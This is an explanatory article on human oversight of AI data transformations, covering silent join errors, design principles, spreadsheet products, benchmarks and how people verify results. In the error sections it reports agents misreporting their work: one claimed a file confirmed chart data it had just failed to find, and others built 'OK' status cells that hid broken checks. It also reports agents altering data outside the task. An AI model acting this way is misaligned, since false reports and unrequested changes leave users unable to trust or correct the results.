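# Human oversight of AI-performed data transformations

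## What does it mean for an AI system to transform data?

Data transformation is any operation that produces new data from existing data, such as filtering a list of customers, joining two tables, adding up sales by month or correcting misspelt place names. People have long done this by hand in spreadsheets or by writing database queries and scripts. AI systems built on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do it from a request in ordinary English. Some work as agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves using tools such as a spreadsheet or a code interpreter (a program that runs the code a model writes). Human oversight means that the person responsible for the data can find out what the system did, judge whether it matches the request, and change it where it does not.

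### Tables and the operations on them

Most of the data in question sits in tables. Each row describes one thing and each column holds one property of it, a layout that OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, a help page, recommends to anyone who uploads a spreadsheet. A small shop's orders might look like this:

| Order | Customer ID | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "C01" | £200 |
| 2 | "C02" | £150 |
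| 3 | "C01" | £100 |
| 4 | "C03 " | £250 |
| 5 | "C02" | £50 |
| 6 | "C03" | £250 |

The quotation marks are there only to show that the customer ID in order 4 has a space after it. On screen, without them, the IDs in orders 4 and 6 look the same. A second table holds the customers' regions:

| Customer ID | Region |
|---|---|
| "C01" | North |
| "C02" | South |
| "C03" | North |

A filter keeps the rows that meet a condition, so "orders of £200 or more" leaves orders 1, 4 and 6. A derived column holds values computed from other columns, such as each amount with 20% tax added. Grouping gathers the rows that share a value and reduces each group to one figure, so grouping by customer gives £300 for C01 and £200 for C02. A join combines two tables by matching a column they share, known as the key. Joining these two on the customer ID puts a region beside each order. Cleaning repairs wrong or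 inconsistent values, such as the one with the stray space. Reshaping changes the layout, for example by turning the regions from rows into columns.

### How an order disappears

Suppose the shop's owner asks an AI system for "total sales by region". The task needs a join, to find each order's region, and then a grouping. The right answer is £800 for the North (orders 1, 3, 4 and 6) and £200 for the South. A system that writes Python might produce two lines:

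```python
joined = orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id")
joined.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
```

These lines use pandas, a widely used Python library for tables. Its merge command performs an "inner" join by default, which keeps only the rows whose key occurs in both tables. The trailing space in "C03 " makes it a different piece of text from "C03", so order 4 has no match and is dropped. The resulting totals, £550 for the North and £200 for the South, omit a quarter of the shop's revenue. The program still finishes normally, with no error message, and both totals look like plausible sales figures.

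This is a silent error, a mistake that raises no error message and leaves a plausible-looking result. Whether a mistake is silent can depend on how the system carries out the step. If the system had looked up each region with Excel's XLOOKUP formula, the same mismatch would have shown #N/A beside order 4, unless the formula was also written to hide errors, as many are.

### Generated code and row-by-row model processing

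The two lines above are generated code. The model reads the request, the column names and perhaps a few sample rows, and writes a program. The computer then runs that program over the whole table without calling the model again. In row-by-row model processing, the system instead sends the model the instruction with one row at a time (or a small batch, in some systems), and the model writes each new value itself.

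*From Interpretation to Compilation* (Dong and Wang, 2026) illustrates the difference with a course catalogue and a request for beginner-friendly courses on machine learning. In the row-by-row version, the model reads each course and answers yes or no. In the code version, the model writes one function that searches the title and subject for terms such as "Deep Learning" and checks that the difficulty column contains "beginner".

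The time and money a transformation takes depend on the number of calls to the model. Processing a table of N rows one row at a time takes N calls. Joining M rows with N rows can take M × N calls, since the model may have to judge every possible pair, so six orders and three customers can take 18. Having the model write code instead takes one call, plus any retries. Over 100 filter requests, Dong and Wang measured an average of 130 seconds row by row, compared with 28 seconds to write the code and about a thousandth of a second to run it. Joins took 703 seconds row by row and 23 seconds with code. On tiny inputs, code can be slower and more expensive. One of their test queries needed only four calls row by row and cost $0.001, while the code for it cost $0.008 and took four times as long.

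Cleaning a large table with generated code costs far less than prompting a model to find and repair individual values. In *TabClean*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) used generated code to clean a 200,000-row table of tax records for $0.08 in model fees. IterClean, an earlier system that takes the value-by-value approach, cost $93.49 for one pass over the same table. However, TabClean takes more human time, because someone must supply correct values for a sample of rows (150 for the tax table). Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes one to two hours per dataset, compared with two to five minutes of human time for IterClean.

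A saved program also gives the same output every time it runs on the same data, unless part of it depends on chance or the date. *Cost-Aware Optimization for Agentic Query Execution* (Nie, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between steps in SQL, the standard language for database queries, and steps that a model performs, which can vary from run to run. Part of that variation is deliberate, because models normally pick each next word with some randomness. Some variation remains even when the developer turns the randomness off, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes. This remaining variation comes from rounding in the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that responses can change with the number and type of processors and with how many requests the server handles together.

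*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these effects are small for words to which the model gives a probability near 0 or 1, and largest for words between 0.2 and 0.8. This suggests that in a column of model-written labels, clear cases will mostly come out the same on a second run, while borderline ones may change. Code generation is subject to the same chance, so two identical requests can produce two programs, only one of which strips stray spaces. But the user can keep one of the programs, and its behaviour is fixed from then on.

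Generated code also leaves behind a written rule. The program that TabClean produced for the tax table contains one rule that turns tax rates such as "7.0" into "7", and another that removes leading zeros from ZIP codes, so that "00627" becomes "627". The ZIP code rule matched the benchmark's answer key, but real US ZIP codes can begin with a zero, so an owner of real tax data might well object to it. They could see the rule in a few lines of code, without searching 200,000 rows for its effects.

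When a model processes data row by row, it leaves behind the instruction, the inputs and the new values. Any explanation it adds is also generated text, which nobody can run to check whether it produces those values. Nie and colleagues give the example of a table of companies with no industry column and a request for the total revenue of healthcare companies. The model can label each company directly, or it can write a query that lists each company's industry, assigning Medtronic to healthcare, for example. Both methods rely on the model's general knowledge and could be wrong about a company with a name as vague as "Genesis", but the query at least includes the guess about Genesis in a line that someone can read and correct.

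Code is not the better choice for every task. Li and Döhmen (2024), in *Towards Efficient Data Wrangling with LLMs using Code Generation*, made an early case for it and showed its limits. They scored results with F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds, on a scale of 0 to 100. On one set of format and unit conversions, code scored 91.6 and row-by-row processing 54.0. When the task was to recognise that two records describe the same thing, code scored 95.5 on a restaurant dataset and 19.7 on a bibliographic one, where matching text was not enough. The scores would be higher with current models than with those of 2024, but some judgements still do not reduce to a rule that fits in a program. Li and Döhmen proposed using code for the regular rows and the model for the rest.

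In the shop's case, a model that read the orders one by one would probably treat "C03 " as C03 and correctly put order 4 in the North. But it might also write "South" beside order 3 for no traceable reason. Row-by-row processing handles untidy values better but leaves the user less to inspect, so work done without code needs its own checking methods.

### What current products do to a file

The large AI companies now build both routes into ordinary office software. In ChatGPT's data analysis feature, the user uploads a copy of a file and the model writes and runs Python on it, leaving the original unchanged. OpenAI advises users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result, and a University of Maine guide directs students to a "View Analysis" option that displays the code.

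Spreadsheet agents work on the user's own file. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, Copilot opens in a mode that edits the workbook directly, and the user can watch the changes and press Stop. A second mode produces a plan for approval first, and a third answers only in the chat. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* adds that users can undo changes or restore earlier versions, and that once they save, everyone with access to the file sees the result.

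Gemini in Google Sheets handles small edits differently from longer jobs. For a small edit, according to Google's help page, Gemini shows a preview card with the proposed action, which takes effect when the user clicks Apply. An Undo button then remains until the next change. In April 2026, Google (2026) announced that Gemini could also build and edit entire spreadsheets in many steps. For these longer jobs, Google's *Build or edit entire spreadsheets with Gemini in Sheets* describes clarifying questions, a plan to review and a stop button.

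Anthropic's Claude for Excel can sort, filter and edit pivot tables (summaries that group and reshape data in one operation). It warns before overwriting existing data, and its answers link to the cells they draw on. Anthropic recommends against using it for audit-critical calculations without verification. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* suggests duplicating important files and asking for a plan before big edits, then reviewing the changed cells. These descriptions come from the makers and establish which controls exist, but not whether users notice a missing order.

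Spreadsheet users can process data row by row with a formula. In Google Sheets, a user can type =AI() with an instruction and a cell reference, for example to sort a customer's message into one of several categories, and copy the formula down a column. Google's documentation describes behavior that affects anyone who has to check the column later. The user cannot undo the function's output, only generate it again, and the sheet's version history lists the user as the author of the edit. Microsoft tested a similar function, =COPILOT(), and its reference page warned that results might differ on recalculation and recommended ordinary formulas for arithmetic and lookups. The function never left preview, and Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* reported a shutdown date of 14 September 2026.

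A spreadsheet also makes it harder to separate the work from its result. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues point out in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) that a program is normally distinct from its output, whereas an agent working in a spreadsheet writes its decisions directly into cells that the user owns and is responsible for.

### What a user could inspect

The shop's owner could discover the loss of order 4 by checking any of three things. The first is the code. Its first line causes the loss, but that line doesn't contain the word "inner", so a reader has to know that the merge command does an inner join by default. The second is the intermediate output, meaning the state of the data after one step and before the final result. In this case it is the joined table, which has five rows where the orders table had six. The third is provenance, also called lineage,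 which is a record of the inputs, operations and actors that produced a piece of data. The owner could use it to trace the North's £550 back to orders 1, 3 and 6, or to trace order 4 forwards and find that it contributed to no result.

Researchers usually test whether people find such errors with a within-subjects study, in which every participant uses both the new tool and a simpler baseline. Sabouri and colleagues, for example, had 16 people do one spreadsheet task with an agent that pauses after each step and another with a version of the agent that lacked its special features. They varied the arrangement across participants so that neither version benefited from an easier task or from practice. Comparing each person with themselves reduces the influence of differences in skill, but a study of 16 people can distinguish only fairly large effects from chance.

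## Which design principles keep the user in charge?

Most of the ideas designers use to keep people in control of AI data tools come from older research on software that guessed what its user wanted. That software was far less capable than a language model, but its wrong guesses could also change the user's data in ways that were hard to spot.

### Acting, asking or waiting

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether to build agents that act for users or better tools that users operate directly. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed combining the two. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the system can take the next step.

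Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read the message on screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it filled in a calendar appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing. When it could not determine the day of the meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. This follows one of his twelve principles, that when the user's goal is uncertain, a system should do less but do it correctly. He also wanted systems to ask about important uncertainties, taking into account how disruptive the question would be, and to let users stop the automation easily and refine its results.

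Horvitz based the choice between acting and waiting on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × (gain from a wanted action) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of an unwanted action)

so the system should act only if *p* is above cost ÷ (cost + gain). Suppose an agent is considering whether to strip the stray space from the shop's customer ID "C03 ". With invented numbers, say that a wanted repair gains 0.6, and that an unwanted one, which might merge two different customers, costs 0.9. The agent should then act only if it is more than 60% sure. If an undo button cuts the cost of an unwanted repair to 0.2, the threshold drops to 25%. Easy undo therefore justifies acting on a weaker guess, but only if the user notices the mistake. An unwanted change that nobody sees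 keeps its full cost.

### Previewing a transform before accepting it

Kandel, Paepcke and colleagues (2011), in *Wrangler*, applied the mixed-initiative approach to data transformation. Their example is a file of crime statistics in which a heading such as "Reported crime in Alaska" stands above each state's yearly figures, with blank rows in between. A user who wants to remove the blank rows goes through four steps:

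1. The user selects two of the blank rows.
2. Wrangler lists possible transforms in short English phrases, including "Delete rows 7,9" and "Delete empty rows".
3. The user moves the pointer over a suggestion, and Wrangler colours the rows that it would delete red. The data has not changed yet.
4. The user clicks the add button beside "Delete empty rows". Wrangler runs the transform and adds its description to a script next to the table.

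If no suggestion fits, the user can give another example. To copy the state names into a separate column, the user selects "Alaska", and Wrangler first proposes taking the characters at positions 18 to 24. That works for Alaska but would shorten Arizona to "Arizon". When the user also selects "Arizona", Wrangler instead proposes taking whatever follows the word "in".

Kandel and colleagues argued that data work should produce an editable, auditable description of the transformations as well as a clean table. In Wrangler, the user can change a detail of an earlier step in the script, switch the step off or undo it. Wrangler then reruns the script and marks in red any later step that no longer works. Users can also attach a note explaining why they took a step, and export the script to run on other files.

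Kandel and colleagues compared Wrangler with Excel in a study of 12 people, using three tasks on small tables. The median time with Wrangler was at most half that with Excel on every task, although the difference across all 12 people was statistically significant on only two. These times don't measure how many mistakes people caught. Participants found the previews more useful than the written descriptions, and those with little programming experience relied almost entirely on the previews. Kandel and colleagues saw a risk in this, because two rules can produce the same preview on current data but behave differently on later data.

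### Choosing between candidate programs

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes a prototype of FlashFill in which the user types the desired result for a row or two instead of picking an operation. The system searches for short programs that reproduce those examples, then fills in the rest of the column. Microsoft released the feature in Excel 2013.

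A few examples usually fit many programs, so the prototype worked out what all of them would produce for each row. If they agreed, it filled in the cell. If they disagreed, it entered the highest-ranked answer and highlighted the cell for the user to check. If no program gave an answer, it entered "??". The user could right-click a cell to choose another answer or type a new one, and the prototype then added that answer to the examples and learned again. No problem in Gulwani's tests needed more than four rounds.

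Highlighting cannot reveal a rule that produces correct output only by coincidence. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted the number of page views for web links in a "pictures" folder, and zero for all other links. The output was correct, but the program had checked for six slashes in the address, which only the picture links happened to contain, instead of the word "pictures". On a later file, it could have returned page views for links in an unrelated folder.

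Displaying the program does not solve this if users cannot read it. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) describes a related Microsoft tool for extracting data from text files. Expert users complained that they could not see how it worked, so Microsoft added an option to display the program. One of them replied, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

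Mayer and colleagues tested two alternatives. One displayed the program in English and offered replacements for each part of it. The other found places where the candidate programs disagreed and asked the user which result was right. Twenty-nine people extracted data from three text files. They used a basic interface for one file and added a different aid for each of the other two. People made fewer errors with either aid and took no longer. The evidence was stronger for the questions (p = 0.01) than for the English descriptions (p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold).

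The two aids differed more in how many people used them. Only 13 of the 29 participants used the program view, even though it opened automatically, while 27 used the questions. More than 50 other people dropped out of the study, so the 29 may have been unusually patient. Still, people seem more willing to judge a concrete result than a description of a rule.

*Predictive Interaction for Data Transformation* (Heer, Hellerstein and Kandel, 2015) turned Wrangler's method into a general design called predictive interaction. The user highlights something of interest in the data and doesn't have to specify an operation. The system predicts several possible next steps and shows what each would do. The user chooses one, perhaps after editing it, and the system converts it into code. The cycle then repeats.

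All three worked at Trifacta, which sold software of this kind. Its early prototype displayed suggestions as regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, and even experienced programmers struggled to choose between them quickly and accurately. The team replaced the notation with a more readable one. They also considered hiding the written transforms behind an expert setting, but usually kept both the transform and its effect on screen. This made the display look more complicated, but it let moderately skilled users see details they valued and helped beginners learn the notation by watching what each transform did.

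### Seven principles

This research supports seven principles for systems that transform data on someone's behalf.

- Show the logic. The program that counted slashes gave the right output for the wrong reason, and only someone who read the rule could have known that it might fail on new data.
- Show the effect on the data. Many users cannot read code, and those who can may not know that a customer ID contains a stray space until they see an order go missing.
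- Keep the source data unchanged. The user needs the original to compare with the result, and to start again if the result is wrong.
- State assumptions. A request for "total sales by region" leaves open what should happen to an order that matches no customer. The system has to choose, and the shop's owner can object only to a choice they know about.
- Allow small corrections. If the only way to fix one step is to repeat the whole request, the system may change parts that were already right, and the user then has to check everything again.
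- Make every step reversible. This lowers the cost of a wrong guess, for the system and for a user who wants to try something. Google's =AI() function, whose output users cannot undo, falls short here.
- Keep a record of each step. The owner may need to explain the figures months later, and a saved script can also process next month's orders.

Following one principle does not make up for neglecting another. A complete record of the shop's join would include the command that dropped order 4, but an owner who can't read code would learn nothing from it.

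### The gulfs of execution, evaluation and envisioning

Designers often organise these principles by the difficulty each one addresses. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces two such difficulties to a 1988 book by Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist. The gulf of execution is the gap between wanting something done and knowing how to make the software do it. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of interpreting what the software has produced. Kandel and colleagues used both terms to explain Wrangler. Its suggestions were meant to narrow the gulf of execution, and its descriptions and previews were meant to narrow the gulf of evaluation.

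*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) describes another difficulty with language models, which is formulating a prompt that will lead to a good output. Unlike a calculator, whose buttons show its fixed set of functions, a chat box accepts any request, so users have to imagine what the system could do and which details it needs.

The shop's owner faces almost no gulf of execution, because typing "total sales by region" is easy. The gulf of evaluation is wide, because the owner receives two plausible totals and no sign that £250 is missing. The owner also faced a gulf of envisioning when writing the request, because to prevent the error they would have had to foresee that some IDs might not match and ask the system to report them.

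Small corrections and reversible steps mainly help with execution, because they give the user simple ways to change the work. Visible logic, visible effects, an untouched original and a record help with evaluation. Stated assumptions help with envisioning, because they show the user details they did not think to specify. A clarifying question does the same before the work starts.

### How much should the user see?

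The principles work against each other when they are all applied to everything at once. An agent that takes thirty steps can present thirty pieces of code, thirty tables and a long list of assumptions, and few people will read them all. Samir Passi argued in 2025 that showing all of an agent's activity is infeasible, and that what is useful depends on the user, the task and the context. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) takes up this argument for selective visibility, which means showing what matters for the task and leaving the rest available on request.

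Chou and colleagues built a tool to help programmers follow an AI agent's changes to a software project. It draws a map of the project with no more than about eight parts, marks the ones the agent has changed, and shows more detail when the programmer clicks on a part. The researchers randomly assigned 16 programmers to work with the map and a chat window or with the chat window alone. Median scores on the main test of understanding were similar, at 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16. The map group tended to do better on how the parts of the project related to each other, and worse on where particular code was. With eight people in each group, these differences are uncertain, and the task was programming rather than data work.

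The argument against selective visibility is that whoever chooses what to display also chooses which errors the user can find. "Matched orders to customers and added up sales by region" would accurately summarize the shop's analysis but leave out the lost order. Making the details available on request helps only if people request them. In the study by Mayer and colleagues, more than half the participants ignored a description of the program that was already open. In Chou and colleagues' study, the map users wanted independent tests and line-by-line comparisons of the code before relying on the agent, yet all eight admitted accepting some changes without really checking them.

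A good selection therefore shows the user where errors are likely. Chou and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and others in which programmers made faster and better-targeted edits to AI-written code when the pieces they would probably need to edit were highlighted. Highlighting based only on the probability that the model had given each piece didn't have this effect. In the shop's case, the message "1 of 6 orders matched no customer" would be more useful than a complete log. But designers can only write warnings for errors they anticipate, so the user still needs access to the code, the intermediate tables and the original data to check for others, even if most people seldom open them.

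### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs that it is malfunctioning, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. The article specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

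These requirements overlap with the seven principles, especially on reversibility and on helping people interpret results. However, Article 14 leaves the design to the provider. It does not specify previews, readable code or an untouched copy of the data, and the measures only have to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Other articles cover record-keeping.

Much everyday data transformation, such as the shop's sales report, falls outside Article 14 because it is not a high-risk use. Even in sensitive fields such as recruitment, the Act exempts some systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task", and its introductory text gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, for instance by using personal data to predict their performance at work.

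The EU planned to apply the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of them, as reported in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the postponed rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as recruitment and credit tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

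## What mistakes does a person have to catch?

How much a person needs to check AI-made data work depends on how often it is wrong and whether the errors are visible. At the end of 2026, even the best agents fail many demanding spreadsheet tasks, and in most of those cases they still produce a complete, tidy result.

### How often do agents get it right?

The best available figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) presents one made up of 70 requests of the kind that professionals send to a colleague along with a file. The requests cover 13 fields, including construction, healthcare and law, and the files hold 2.18 million filled cells. Fifty-eight of the requests never use the word "tab" or "sheet", so the agent usually has to work out where the answer is.

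Each request comes with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that a good answer must meet. The rubrics contain 791 criteria, about 11 per request. A second AI agent, which can open the file, judges each criterion, and an attempt passes only if it meets every one. Garre and colleagues tested 20 model configurations in September 2026, with five attempts at each request. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first, passing 38.3% of its attempts, and the median configuration passed 19.3%.

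The scores are low partly by design. The professionals based their requests on tasks that AI models had already failed, so the requests are harder than a typical day's work. An attempt also passes only if it meets every criterion. A system that met each of 11 criteria 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 40% of its attempts. Garre and colleagues graded only the text of the answer, so the scores measure how well agents find and interpret data, not how well they edit a workbook.

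*SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents edit workbooks, using 321 tasks based on company accounts and other business data. In 197 of them, the agent fills in missing parts of a workbook. In another 100, it has to find and repair planted errors without being told where they are, and in the remaining 24 it makes charts. An average task involves 12 worksheets and changes to about 600 cells. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 34.9% overall and 12% on repairing errors.

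A workbook counted as correct only if every cell matched the experts' version, except in the chart tasks. On the financial modelling tasks, Opus 4.6 put the right value in 90% of the cells that needed changing, but it got only 34% of the workbooks entirely right. These models date from early 2026, and current ones would probably do better. On *GDP.xlsx*, Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models Zhu and colleagues tested.

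A third benchmark, MBABench-2.0, requires agents to build financial models from scratch. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes its 101 tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. To pass, a workbook must give the right answer to every question about its results and break no more than a few of 129 criteria, most of which concern good practice, such as keeping typed-in numbers out of formulas. The top agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. On calculations alone, the most accurate agent got 59% of the medium and harder tasks right.

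Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76.7% on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* in October 2026, but no agent using that model passed more than 16% of the tasks in MBABench-2.0. A score therefore means little without a description of the tasks and of what counts as a pass.

Agents are also inconsistent. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a benchmark in which every model attempts 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, five times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 81% of the questions correctly at least once but only 41% correctly every time. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, answered 54% correctly all five times. By December, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 62.5%. So if an agent gets a monthly report right once, a person can't assume the next one will be correct unless the agent reuses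 the same code.

### Why agents go wrong

Poeltl and colleagues looked for the cause of every wrong calculation in their tests. In 44% of the failed attempts, the agent had misread the instructions, for example by paying staff a full monthly salary twice a month. In another 28%, the agent lacked professional judgement, for example when it repaid debt only from cash and left an agreed credit line unused. Technical failures, such as blank answer cells, accounted for 15%, and mistakes in carrying out clear instructions for 11%. In the remaining 2%, the agent let an implausible result through. One agent allowed the share of customers using a product to grow past 100%, which made the market look about 50 times too large.

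Misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the wrong attempts by agents built on Claude and GPT models, compared with 52% for the weaker agents. The stronger agents made far fewer mistakes in building the workbook but misread no less often.

Two other analyses had similar findings. Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models and found that in 57% of them the model had committed early to a wrong interpretation. Zhu and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.6 into six categories. The two most common were inspecting the workbook too little and changing the wrong cells. The rest were misunderstanding the task, running out of turns, producing the wrong format, and other problems. In one case, the agent filled gaps in a bank's financial model with textbook formulas, without checking which rows held the figures it needed, and got 3 of 73 cells right.

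When an agent has misunderstood the request, its code can run perfectly and do exactly what it appears to do, so looking for bugs will not reveal the problem. The reviewer has to compare the code with what they meant to ask for.

Agents also tend to accept bad data that triggers no error message. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents by planting faults in the data their tools returned. All five did worst when the data was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The strongest agent scored 29 out of 40 on these faults and 76 out of 80 on the rest, which included explicit errors such as denied access.

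### Sorting errors by what would expose them

The table sorts common errors by the check that would expose them, rather than by cause. Causes matter to whoever builds the agent, but the person checking the result needs to know where to look.

| Error | Example | What would expose it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operation | An agent added a payroll-tax payment to a company's cash instead of subtracting it. | Reading the formula or code for that step | Poeltl and colleagues |
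| Wrong column or row | Seven agents gave the balance of a company's share capital, 933.6 million, when the question asked for the cash-flow movement, 26.4 million. | Checking which cells the calculation uses | Poeltl and colleagues |
| Unstated assumption | Agents compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. | A list of the definitions used, read by someone who knows the business | Poeltl and colleagues |
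| Dirty values | Three of five agents gave a 2011 census figure as India's current population. | Looking at the source values and their dates | *AgentCheck* |
| Dropped or duplicated rows | An agent modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46. | Comparing row counts and totals before and after each step | Poeltl and colleagues |
| Missing items | An agent listed six of the nine rental agreements that met a request. | Searching the source again | Garre and colleagues |
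| Fixed number in place of a formula | An agent answered all 130 questions about its model correctly but typed in the dates and the ten-year horizon. | Changing an input and seeing whether the results follow | Poeltl and colleagues |

Some errors belong in more than one row. The shop's lost order is a dropped row, but its cause is a dirty value. In one of Zhu and colleagues' cases, an agent calculating a company's debt-to-equity ratio copied part of a neighbouring formula that counted both short-term and long-term borrowing, while the experts counted only long-term borrowing. For one period the agent's ratio was 0.46 and the experts' was 0.23. The formula shows which cells the agent used, but analysts define debt in both ways, so only someone who knows which definition the company uses could call the result wrong.

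A typed-in number is an unusual mistake because it may do no harm at first. The result is correct when the agent delivers it, so comparing it with the source data reveals no error. The error appears only when someone changes the start date or adds a year.

Agents sometimes add their own checks, which can also be wrong. Poeltl and colleagues describe a workbook by Grok 4.6 with a cell that displays "OK" unless one of the checks above it reads "FAIL". A broken check displays an Excel error such as #VALUE! instead of "FAIL", so the cell still shows "OK". Poeltl and colleagues found status cells that hid broken checks in dozens of workbooks. In one of Zhu and colleagues' chart tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 searched its output file for the chart, found no matches, and then stated that the file confirmed all four data series were present.

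### Why omissions are harder to find than wrong entries

A list can include an item that does not belong, which is a failure of correctness, or omit one that does, which is a failure of completeness. Garre and colleagues test for both in 39 of their 70 tasks, using rubrics that require every item in a set and forbid any extra item.

One request was for a table of "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks". A break is a clause that lets someone end a rental agreement early. The model Muse Spark 1.3 found all six tenancies whose discounts were ending but missed three that qualified only because the tenant could use a break clause. These were on a separate tab, where a filter hid one of them.

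The F1 score combines precision (how much of the answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it contains). Here, precision is 6 out of 6, or 100%, and recall is 6 out of 9, or 67%. A property manager could look up all six tenancies in the workbook and find that every one belonged in the table. This check could never reveal the three missing tenancies, because it covers only those already in the table. To find them, the manager would have to check the whole workbook against both conditions, which is the job they had given to the agent.

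Spot checks have the same problem. Suppose the workbook held 200 tenancies and the agent left out 194, including the three missing ones. Checking 20 of the 194 at random would catch at least one of the three only 28% of the time. If the agent had instead listed nine tenancies and three of them were wrong, checking three of the nine at random would catch at least one error 76% of the time.

Omissions are easier to find when the reviewer knows how many items to expect. Matching orders to customers should keep every order, so a drop from six rows to five is a clear warning. But a filter is supposed to remove rows, so a reviewer can't tell from the table of six tenancies that there should be nine.

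A user can confirm that something is in a file by looking at one cell, but to confirm that something is absent, they have to search every tab. Garre and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra which products had the certifications they needed for production. It recommended two and stated that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification. Another tab did identify them, and it showed that only one of the products was ready. In another task, the answer was in a diagram pasted onto a sheet, where a search of the cells would not find it.

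### Where the 27% figure comes from

An agent can also return the right answer but damage the data along the way. Sabouri and colleagues, who argue for spreadsheet agents that pause after each step, write that up to 27% of agent failures involve such hidden damage. They cite *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 45 systems. The survey attributes the figure to DSEval, a benchmark of 825 problems from *Benchmarking Data Science Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

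DSEval checks the agent's answer and whether the agent changed data it should have left alone. Zhang and colleagues call such a change an "intact violation" when the solution is otherwise almost correct. It typically happens when an agent needs a temporary column for a calculation and alters the original table to make one. For instance, an agent that added tax by overwriting the shop's amounts would answer the first request correctly, then tax the same sales again on the next request.

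The 27% figure is a poor guide to how often this happens today. It is a share of failures, so if an agent failed 40% of its tasks, 27% of those failures would be about 11% of all tasks. It is also a maximum ("up to"), and Rahman and colleagues do not say which agent or set of problems produced it. The agents in DSEval date from early 2024 and wrote code in notebooks rather than editing spreadsheets. Rahman and colleagues refer to failures in which the final output is correct, but in Sabouri and colleagues' paper the wording has shifted to "correct-looking results", which could include wrong ones.

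The problem still occurs in more recent cases. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had to correct the font colours in a financial model, but it changed a value from −0.3 to 0.3. In the bank's model, it broke working formulas by filling cells that they needed to be empty. Someone who checked only the cells they had asked the agent to change would miss this damage. To find it, they would have to compare the whole workbook with an untouched copy.

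## How do people check AI-made data work?

People who check AI-made data work mostly run the code, look at the result and decide whether it seems reasonable. A minority read the code, and few compare the result with anything outside their conversation with the AI. The evidence comes from surveys, interviews and recordings of people at work. These methods show how people check and what gets in their way, but they can't establish what share of errors people find, because in ordinary work nobody has a list of the errors.

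### What people report doing

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts by researchers who write code, most of them at US universities. Each researcher described one recent task they had done with an AI tool and how they decided whether the output was acceptable. The most common task was data handling, such as merging, filtering or reshaping tables (24% of accounts).

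In 53% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code. In 23% they inspected the output, in 19% they read the code, and in 16% they looked at a chart. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned asking another person.

Running the code is a weak check for data handling, since even the shop's two lines of Python would pass it. Of the 121 people who described data handling, 26 mentioned no other check. One of the more careful people made two small files whose right answer was easy to work out, then ran the code on them.

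O'Brien and colleagues argue that a check should be judged by whether it brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the AI, such as a hand calculation, a result from an earlier program or another person's review. Running the code or asking the same AI to explain it adds no outside evidence. The shop's owner could add up the six orders, which come to £1,000, and see that the two regional totals come to only £750. This takes a minute and requires no understanding of the code. In the survey, 8% of accounts described a comparison with a known result and 1% described a calculation by hand.

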